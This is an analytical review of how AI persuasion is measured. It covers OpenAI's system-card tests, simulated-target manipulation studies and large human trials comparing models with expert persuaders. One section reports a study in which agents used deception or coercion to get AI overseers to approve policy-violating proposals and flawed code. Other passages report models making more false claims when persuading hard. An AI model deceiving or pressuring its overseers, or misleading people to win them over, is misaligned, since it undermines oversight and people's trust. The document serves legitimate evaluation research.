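| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-3.5 50.2%; GPT-4o 78.1%; o1-mini 69.5%; o1-preview 81.8% | o1-mini 47%; o1-preview 54% | |
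| o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 about 80–90% | o1 47% (unreleased version) | Newer GPT-4o; final version of o1-preview |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini about 80–90% | o1 53%; o3-mini below 50% | o1's result reversed |
| Deep research, February 2025 | All models about 80–90% | None | Political test dropped |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | None | None | ChangeMyView dropped |

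The September edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* shows a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and little or none after that. The scores changed in the December 2024 edition, which warns of slight differences because OpenAI had switched to a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview. But people graded the ChangeMyView test, so the switch doesn't explain why o1-mini's score rose by about ten points or more. This unexplained rise is larger than most of the differences between models in September. From December on, OpenAI described all its models as being in the same band, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

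In the political test, the changes to GPT-4o mattered more because other models were compared against it. In September, o1-preview won slightly more than half of its comparisons, but in December the newer GPT-4o beat it. The December figure for o1 comes from a version without safety measures, because the released version refused to write political messages. In January, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* put o1 ahead of GPT-4o. So within two months, OpenAI published opposite results on which model wrote more persuasively.

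### Getting money and planting a word

OpenAI's two other tests are conversations between models. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist. GPT-4o plays the target, who has just received $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations and measures how many end in a payment and how much of the possible $100,000 the con artist collects.

In MakeMeSay, the tested model has a secret codeword, such as "crate", and must get GPT-4o to say it first. For example, it might ask how farmers transport apples. Afterwards, GPT-4o learns about the game and tries to guess the codeword. The tested model wins only if GPT-4o has said the word and can't guess it.

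In the table, an arrow shows the change from the version without safety measures to the released version.

| Model and date of card | Payments received | Money collected | MakeMeSay wins | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, September 2024 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% | |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.8% → 0.7% | 2.1% → 0.1% | 48.1% → 38.9% | |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 25.8% → 11.6% | 4.6% → 3.2% | 49.8% → 49.0% | |
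| o1, December 2024 | 24% → 27% | 5% → 4% | About 20 points above GPT-4o | Newer GPT-4o |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 79% → lower | 9% → lower | 73% → 62% | |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 36% | 21% | 24% | Unreleased versions left out |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 57% | Below 21% | 72% | |

Much of the variation in MakeMePay scores comes from refusals. OpenAI says o1-mini and o1-preview did worse after safety measures mainly because they refused to play the con artist. If the released o1-mini succeeded as often as the earlier version when it tried, it must have refused about 95% of the time. The safety measures made almost no difference to o1-preview's score in MakeMeSay, probably because the instructions present the task as a harmless game.

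A drop in refusals can also look like a gain in persuasive skill. The payment rate rose from 11.6% for the released o1-preview to 27% for the released o1, but without safety measures, o1 did no better than o1-preview. The released o1 was most likely more willing to play the con artist, not better at it, though the newer GPT-4o may also have been easier or harder to persuade.

Success also depends on whether we count payments or the total money collected. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3, which won many payments but less money than deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports. Dividing the money collected by the number of payments gives an average of about $58 for deep research and $11 for the unreleased o3-mini. A con artist who gets $58 from a third of the targets makes more than one who gets $11 from four-fifths of them, despite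 a much lower payment rate.

OpenAI observed that success in MakeMeSay seemed to rise with model intelligence, but deep research was an exception. It solved 68% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, against 38% for GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* reports that it won only 24% of its MakeMeSay games, a lower share than GPT-4o. A model that writes long, structured reports may be bad at steering a casual chat, even if it reasons well.

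### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI rated every model from o1-preview to GPT-4.5 as medium for persuasion, although the rate at which its released models obtained payments in testing rose from 11.6% to 57%. OpenAI also considered factors besides test scores. It argued, for example, that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion campaigns.

In the deep research and GPT-4.5 cards, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion. It argued that persuasive writing is only part of the risk, because the effect also depends on how people personalise the content, distribute it and repeat it over time. The influence operations it had found on its own platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which none of its tests measured.

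Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, which has three tracked categories. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

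Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion isn't one of the framework's research categories. Those categories cover possible severe risks that don't yet meet the criteria, and OpenAI says it is developing better tests for these risks. Weaknesses in the old persuasion tests therefore don't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of the research categories too.

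OpenAI's framework no longer requires a persuasion rating for each new model, but the EU's code of practice still requires the company to assess its most advanced models for harmful manipulation.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm. It covers only direct interactions between people and AI, so it excludes mass-produced social media posts like those in OpenAI's political test. Google has tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, using methods based on trials with people rather than simulated targets.

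A threshold is useful for deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, but it doesn't measure progress. Two successive models can both fall below it even if the newer one is much more persuasive.

### Ten models try to change opinions and votes

Other researchers have continued to test persuasion with simulated targets. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten recent models. Each model tried to reverse a target model's opinion in one experiment and to manipulate how the target voted in another. The table gives the average change of opinion, how often the opinion moved at all in the intended direction, and how often the voting manipulation succeeded.

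| Model | Average opinion shift | Any opinion shift | Voting manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Grok-4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
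| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

The two experiments rank the models quite differently. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between average opinion shift and voting manipulation is 0.47, with a standard error of about 0.33. Doubao-Seed-1.8 was the least likely to move the target's opinion but the best at manipulating votes.

Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models or for reasoning models. Some of their size comparisons involve models whose developers don't disclose the size, but Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, beat Kimi-K2, which has a trillion, in both experiments. On voting, the four models they list as reasoning models averaged 81%, the same as the other six. That comparison is weak because the models also differ in many other ways. They also list Gemini 3 Pro as a standard model but later discuss it as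 a reasoning model.

GPT-5.2's low scores are also ambiguous because the model may be bad at persuading or may have been reluctant to try, and the published rates don't separate the two.

Despite these results, the report concludes that today's reasoning models are much more persuasive than previous generations. The ten results can't support this, since they include no older models. The report also gives scores for eight mostly earlier models against two versions of Qwen-2.5. These models shifted opinions by about 3.3 on average, compared with 3.9 for the ten newer ones, but the newer models may have had an easier target. A summary of the laboratory's previous experiment with human participants offers better support, because more capable models were more persuasive in that experiment.

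### Persuading an overseer

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether models could influence other models in workplace scenarios. In one scenario, an operations agent asks a compliance agent to approve a proposal, though the company's data protection policy gives grounds to reject it. In the others, the reviewing agent assesses code with a security flaw or a research report that departs from its registered plan. The researchers told the agent making the request to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared approval rates with those from runs without that instruction.

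Across the three scenarios, the instruction to persuade raised approval by 18.9 percentage points, the instruction to deceive by 31.2, and the instruction to coerce by 5.7. Persuasion here means using arguments or framing without lies or threats. It is broader than rational persuasion because it can include social pressure.

Some agents ignored their instructions, so Smith and colleagues also calculated the effects using only runs in which the agent used the assigned method and broke no rules. The effect of persuasion hardly changed (17.7 points), while the effect of coercion rose to 15.0. The coercion figure may be too high, because agents might have been more likely to make threats when threats had a good chance of working. Another estimate of the coercion effect, designed to avoid this problem, is about 6 to 10 points.

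The study found no clear ranking of models by persuasiveness, and results varied with the scenario. Persuasion significantly raised approval in 29 of the 50 combinations of scenario, persuader and overseer.

The agents worked as equals in two further tests. In negotiations over a meeting time, deception got an agent a much better result, but the gains from persuasion were mostly lost because more negotiations ended without an agreement. In a simulated research project, persuasion made a partner 21 percentage points more likely to switch to an unproductive line of work.

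### When scores from two releases are comparable

A new model's score is comparable with an older model's only if the rest of the test, including the claims, posts or codewords, stays the same. It's probably easier to make someone say "exhausted" than "crate", so a new list of words could raise every score in MakeMeSay. Reusing items can also cause problems if developers have published them, because newer models may have seen them in training. Keeping the items private would avoid this.

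The test harness must also stay the same, including how many chances the model gets. In Smith and colleagues' overseer tests, the runs without special instructions ended at the overseer's first decision, but the influencing agents could keep trying after a rejection. If an overseer approved requests at random 10% of the time, four chances would raise the approval rate to 34% without any persuasion. A developer that allowed more turns when testing a new release would give the new model the same kind of advantage over the old one.

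To compare persuasion scores across releases, a developer has to use the same version of the same target model. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion and tested eight persuaders on it before and after. The training changed the persuaders' ranking, moving o4-mini from last to third and Gemini 2.5 Flash from second to a tie for fifth. The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.2. A developer that updates its target between releases therefore can't correct the old scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

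Developers sometimes have to replace targets, for example because another company has withdrawn them. They should then test the older model against the new targets as well. Suppose an older model gets payments from 30% of the old targets but only 15% of the new ones. If its successor gets payments from 25% of the new targets, it is the better persuader, even though its score is lower than the older model's original 30%.

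GPT-5.1 played Avalon more patiently when it had more time to reason, and extra reasoning time could also make a new model look more persuasive. To find out whether reasoning helps persuasion, researchers should vary the reasoning setting on one model rather than compare reasoning models from some companies with standard models from others.

Finally, researchers need to treat refusals the same way for every model, whether they count them as failures or leave them out. OpenAI's early system cards helped separate ability from willingness by including versions without safety measures. OpenAI left these versions out in February 2025 because its new models didn't refuse the tasks. That is reasonable if the models really don't refuse, but a model that makes only a partial attempt can score below its ability without refusing.

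Even when all these conditions hold, a newer model may recognise the test and not behave as it would in ordinary use. The most reliable comparison is still to run old and new models together, as Dementaviciute and colleagues later did with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

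## Model size, training and persuasion in large human trials

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with Oxford and other universities to measure how well 19 models persuade people. The researchers compared small and large models in the same experiments and varied their training and prompts. Larger models were more persuasive, but changing a model's training or prompt could increase its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A 2026 trial also found newer models persuasive, but contradicts the earlier finding about prompts.

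### How the trials worked

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant received one of 707 political issues at random, rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their views. The treatment groups then had a text conversation with a model trying to move them towards a set position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

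A computer randomly assigned people to groups, so stubborn and easily persuaded people should be about equally common in each. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, so it measures movement along the opinion scale, not the share of people who changed sides. The researchers also randomised the model, its prompt and whether it received personal information.

Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group. The rate differed slightly between groups, which can make the groups less alike. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

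Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The table shows how much each change to a model added, and the effect before the change, both in points on the opinion scale.

| Change | Points added | Effect before the change |
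|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, developers' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 | 8.5 |

### What a larger model adds

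Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses in a model's initial training. It grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), and each doubling adds only about half a point.

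This estimate mixes models that had different post-training. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained open models of different sizes for conversation on the same 100,000 dialogues. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters used about 50 times as much compute as the version with 8 billion, so this trend implies a gap of about 3.1 points.

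There was no clear trend among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The estimate was 0.32 points for each tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Larger models in this group may still be more persuasive, but differences in post-training make the effect of size hard to see.

### Do larger models argue better?

Larger models may be more persuasive simply because they are better at following instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, using single messages instead of conversations. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and showed them to some of the 25,982 participants. A tenfold increase in parameters raised persuasiveness by about 2.9 points, but the gains shrank so quickly with size that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly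 more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B.

The researchers then gave each model a task-completion score out of 3, based on whether its messages were readable, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less had almost no effect on opinions. When the researchers included this score in their analysis, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

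Suppose every usable message moves its readers by 8 points and every unusable one moves nobody. A large model that always writes a usable message has an average effect of 8 points, while a small model that writes an unusable message 30% of the time has an average effect of 5.6 points. The large model has no advantage if we compare only the usable messages.

The real evidence is weaker than this example. Larger models almost always had higher task-completion scores, so the effects of size and task completion are hard to separate with only 24 models. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis in advance. And because the score measures only basic competence, a passable message and a brilliant one both get full marks. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, cautiously calls task completion a "potential mediator",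 meaning a possible route by which size affects persuasion.

The leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores for task completion, so further gains in persuasion would have to come from something else. The later experiments found that size still helped in conversations, where a model has to answer objections and recall relevant facts. But their main analysis doesn't adjust for task completion, so some of that gain may also come from small models failing at the task.

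### Two versions of GPT-4o

In the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o and models trained with more compute. The compute figures are outside estimates, in units of 10²⁵ calculations.

| Model | Estimated compute | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 46 | 9.05 |

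The newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive of the four, although Grok 3 probably used about twelve times as much compute. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, slightly more than the 3.2 points the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

The researchers attribute the gap to post-training, assuming the two versions are otherwise the same. That assumption is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either.

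Two tests of "GPT-4o" can therefore give quite different results if they use different versions, a weakness that OpenAI's political writing test shared.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

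The other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how participants' opinions had changed. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

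Suppose a participant opposes a new railway because of its cost. One draft reply lists the economic benefits, and another compares the cost with that of widening a motorway. If the reward model predicts a final opinion of 52 after the first and 56 after the second, the system sends the second. The reward model only chooses among replies the persuading model could already write, so the persuading model hasn't learned anything.

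The method works best when the replies differ in persuasiveness, and it gains nothing when they are all equally persuasive. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation s and the reward model predicts it perfectly, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.63s better than a typical one, and the best of 20 is 1.87s better.

Choosing replies added 2.3 points for the Llama models but only 0.6 for models that companies had already post-trained. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may be because the companies' models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. The smallest Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which fits the maximum gain of 51% that the researchers report for post-training and made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the trend for open models, matching the average gain of 2.3 points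 would take about 19 times as much training compute.

A new generation could therefore become more persuasive without becoming much more capable overall. Testing a model as released may also understate how persuasive someone else could make it, especially if the model is open.

### Facts, stories and personal details

The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others included instructions to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen at length before arguing. The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most effective, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appealing to moral values and listening first were both less effective than the basic prompt.

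Personal information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial rating and explanation. In others, the researchers used training or a reward model that also drew on details such as age, education and political party. Every model could adapt its arguments to what participants said during the conversation, so the experiment measured the effect of having extra information about a person, not the effect of tailoring an argument.

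Combining the most effective methods gave larger effects. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, it was 26.1 points.

These figures come from paid volunteers. Weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. Participants talked for nine minutes on average, though they could have left after two turns without losing their basic fee. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to have long political discussions with AI outside an experiment.

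### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why some conversations were more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100, and claims above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Prompts that led models to make more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone or structure of a model's response, which could account for some of the prompt's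 effect.

Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy was usually lower in the most persuasive conditions. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, a conversation with 25 claims would contain about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 in a conversation with 10 claims.

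Newer models weren't consistently more accurate either. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the earlier August version. GPT-4.5 was less accurate than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. But among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate.

The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary of the study, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. In one test, the largest Llama model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts. But its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected any benefit from lying. A comparison of all the conditions provides better evidence.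 False claims were not linked to greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Rewarding a model for persuasion can also encourage it to mislead. In a 2025 training experiment, El and Zou rewarded models for winning over simulated rather than human audiences, and the models sold more but also misled more.

Accuracy scores can't show whether a more persuasive model is better at reasoning or at manipulation, because a false claim may be an honest mistake.

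### Newer models and a different result for facts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using two US issues: a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In August 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. In November, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, and retested Grok 4.

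Their main measure is the share of people who take the model's side after the conversation, compared with a control group. It isn't comparable with the 0–100 opinion scale. Almost every model followed its instructions in every conversation, and there was only one refusal in the November trial, so refusals don't explain the differences between models.

In August, the models increased support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while participants typically exchanged seven turns with a model, so the extra time may explain some of the gap. The video also couldn't answer questions, unlike the expert persuaders that other researchers compared with AI in 2026.

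Each model received either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction from the UK experiments to use facts and evidence. The table shows the November results in percentage points, with standard errors of about 2 to 5 points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Facts prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
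| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least. But this ranking depends on averaging the results from the two prompts. GPT-5 comes first with the plain prompt and last with the facts prompt. A similar drop in August, when GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points with the facts prompt, suggests the result for GPT-5 wasn't chance. Researchers who compare generations with a single prompt may therefore mistake a model's response to that prompt for its general ability to persuade.

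To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Using named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, and GPT-5 did this especially often with the plain prompt. However, a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

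This result shows that a prompt that works well for one generation of models may be a poor choice for the next. It doesn't show that the earlier finding about facts was wrong, because the UK experiments tested older models on hundreds of issues and this trial tested newer models on only two. Facts may help less on a familiar subject such as the minimum wage, where many participants already know the main arguments.

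Chen and colleagues also conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their evidence for this is limited, because they didn't test most of the older models alongside the newer ones. Raw scores from August and November aren't comparable either, because in August the models argued for one fixed position on each issue, while in November they always argued against the participant's existing view.

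Grok 4 took part in both trials, so we can use it as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. All three changes favour the newer models. But each has a margin of error of roughly 5 points if we treat the estimates as independent, and the change in design between the trials may have affected some models more than others.

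### Why a meta-analysis found no difference between model families

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. Overall, models and people were about equally persuasive. The differences between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models were not statistically significant (p = 0.596).

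The analysis had low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real difference, so its result doesn't show that the model families are equally persuasive. It had five results for GPT-3 models, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude. The seven studies had thousands of participants, but the studies also differed in their topics, formats and measures, and more participants would not remove those differences.

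The analysis measures effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. It estimated Claude to be 0.10 standard deviations below GPT-4, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.10. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that interval runs from 9 points worse to 3 points better. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would be about 0.12 standard deviations. With this margin of error, the analysis would detect a gap that size only about one time in five.

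All the GPT-3 results came from single messages, and all the Claude results came from conversations, so a difference between these two model families could be due to the format. Each study also compared models with its own human persuaders, who may have been more or less skilled than those in the other studies.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to account for format, subject and model family at the same time. In that analysis, GPT-3 models were significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 models, and Claude models were significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 models. The researchers warn that these estimates may be unreliable because they fitted six numbers to only 12 results. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

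## AI against expert human persuaders

Comparing models with one another can't show whether any of them persuades better than a skilled person. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. But the experts could send only one message, so they couldn't answer objections or adapt to the reader.

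*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in live text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work, which shares several authors with the 2025 trials of model size and training. In four preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data), AI models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The models were more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They lost their lead over the debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people do, and most of their effect on opinions had faded some months later.

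### Who the human persuaders were

The least prepared group was 132 random workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. A second group came from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people. The researchers invited roughly the best 10% of the persuaders to compete against AI, and 87 took part.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and the other groups had to argue for the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and practised on real participants. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and received the issues a week in advance.

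Every group except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. Someone half as persuasive as AI would earn £7.50 per conversation, close to the tournament winners' average of about £8.

### How the contests worked

Each participant rated a position on UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant at random with a human persuader or an AI model. The two exchanged messages for up to ten turns, though the participant could leave after two. The conversations took a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the position again afterward. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

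The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, which accounts for any effect of talking to a chatbot or answering the same questions twice. As in the 2025 trials, each effect is the difference from the control group in points on the opinion scale.

The statistical analysis adjusts for the issue and the participant's initial rating. It also accounts for the similar results that one persuader's conversations tend to have. This matters most for the canvassers because there were only 19 of them across their 975 conversations, so a few unusually good or bad canvassers could heavily affect the average.

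The table shows each human group's average effect and AI's lead over it, both in points. Forty-three of the elite debaters returned for a second study and made up the coached group.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
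| Coached elite debaters | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The margin of error for each lead is about 1.5 points, so chance doesn't explain any of them. AI was also ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies, because an average can hide a few very persuasive individuals. The best, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4.0 less than AI. The method pulls each estimate towards the group average because results from a few dozen conversations are noisy, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every persuader had been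 exactly as good as AI.

Between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before giving a final rating. In the first two studies, fewer people left the AI and control conversations than the human ones, which could have distorted the comparison. AI's lead remained above zero when the researchers recalculated it under the least favourable assumptions about who had left.

### Comparing older and newer models

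The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, so Anthropic and OpenAI each had an older and a newer model. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as the most consistently successful. In *Import AI 462* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the two Claude models as the strongest. That puts the older Claude model ahead of the newer GPT model, so differences between developers may be at least as large as those between generations. Chen and colleagues also found Claude the most persuasive in their trials.

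The experiments weren't designed to compare generations, though. They ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.6 until February 2026, so it can't have been included from the start. Participants recruited in different months may differ, and the news can change how easily they are persuaded. One of the ten positions was that the UK should back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory, and an argument for it might work better or worse after a week of fighting or talks. Comparing each model with a control group from the same study removes only part of this problem.

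AI's average effect, calculated by adding its lead to the human effect, was about 12.9 points in the first study, 13.8 in the second and 12.8 in the third. These averages did not rise steadily as newer models became available. But each average combines several models, so weaker results from one could hide an improvement in another.

The choice of prompt may also have favoured some models. In the three studies of opinions, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, because this had worked best in 2025. But a similar instruction made GPT-5 much less persuasive in the trials by Chen and colleagues. If GPT-5.4 responds the same way, its score here understates how persuasive it could be with another prompt.

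The difference between the 9.4-point average effect in the 2025 trials and the roughly 13 points in these studies also can't be credited to newer models. The earlier trials covered 707 issues, while these studies used ten that champion debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well.

### Coaching the debaters

In games such as chess and Go, people have improved by studying the programs that beat them. To see if debaters could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its prompt, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's opinion. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

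They then tried again on the same issues. Their messages were 19% longer than before, and they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. They were still 4.1 points behind AI.

Eight hours is little time to change habits that debaters had built over an average of nine years. The result therefore doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training, though no amount of practice would let a debater type as fast as a language model.

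### Slowing the AI down

In the first study, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words. The AI began replying in less than a second and averaged 294 words per reply. The second study therefore included a constrained AI, which had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to an average of 51 words.

Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers changed the target in the prompt each day. If Ē is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the conversations already completed, the new target is

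(Ē − pM) / (1 − p)

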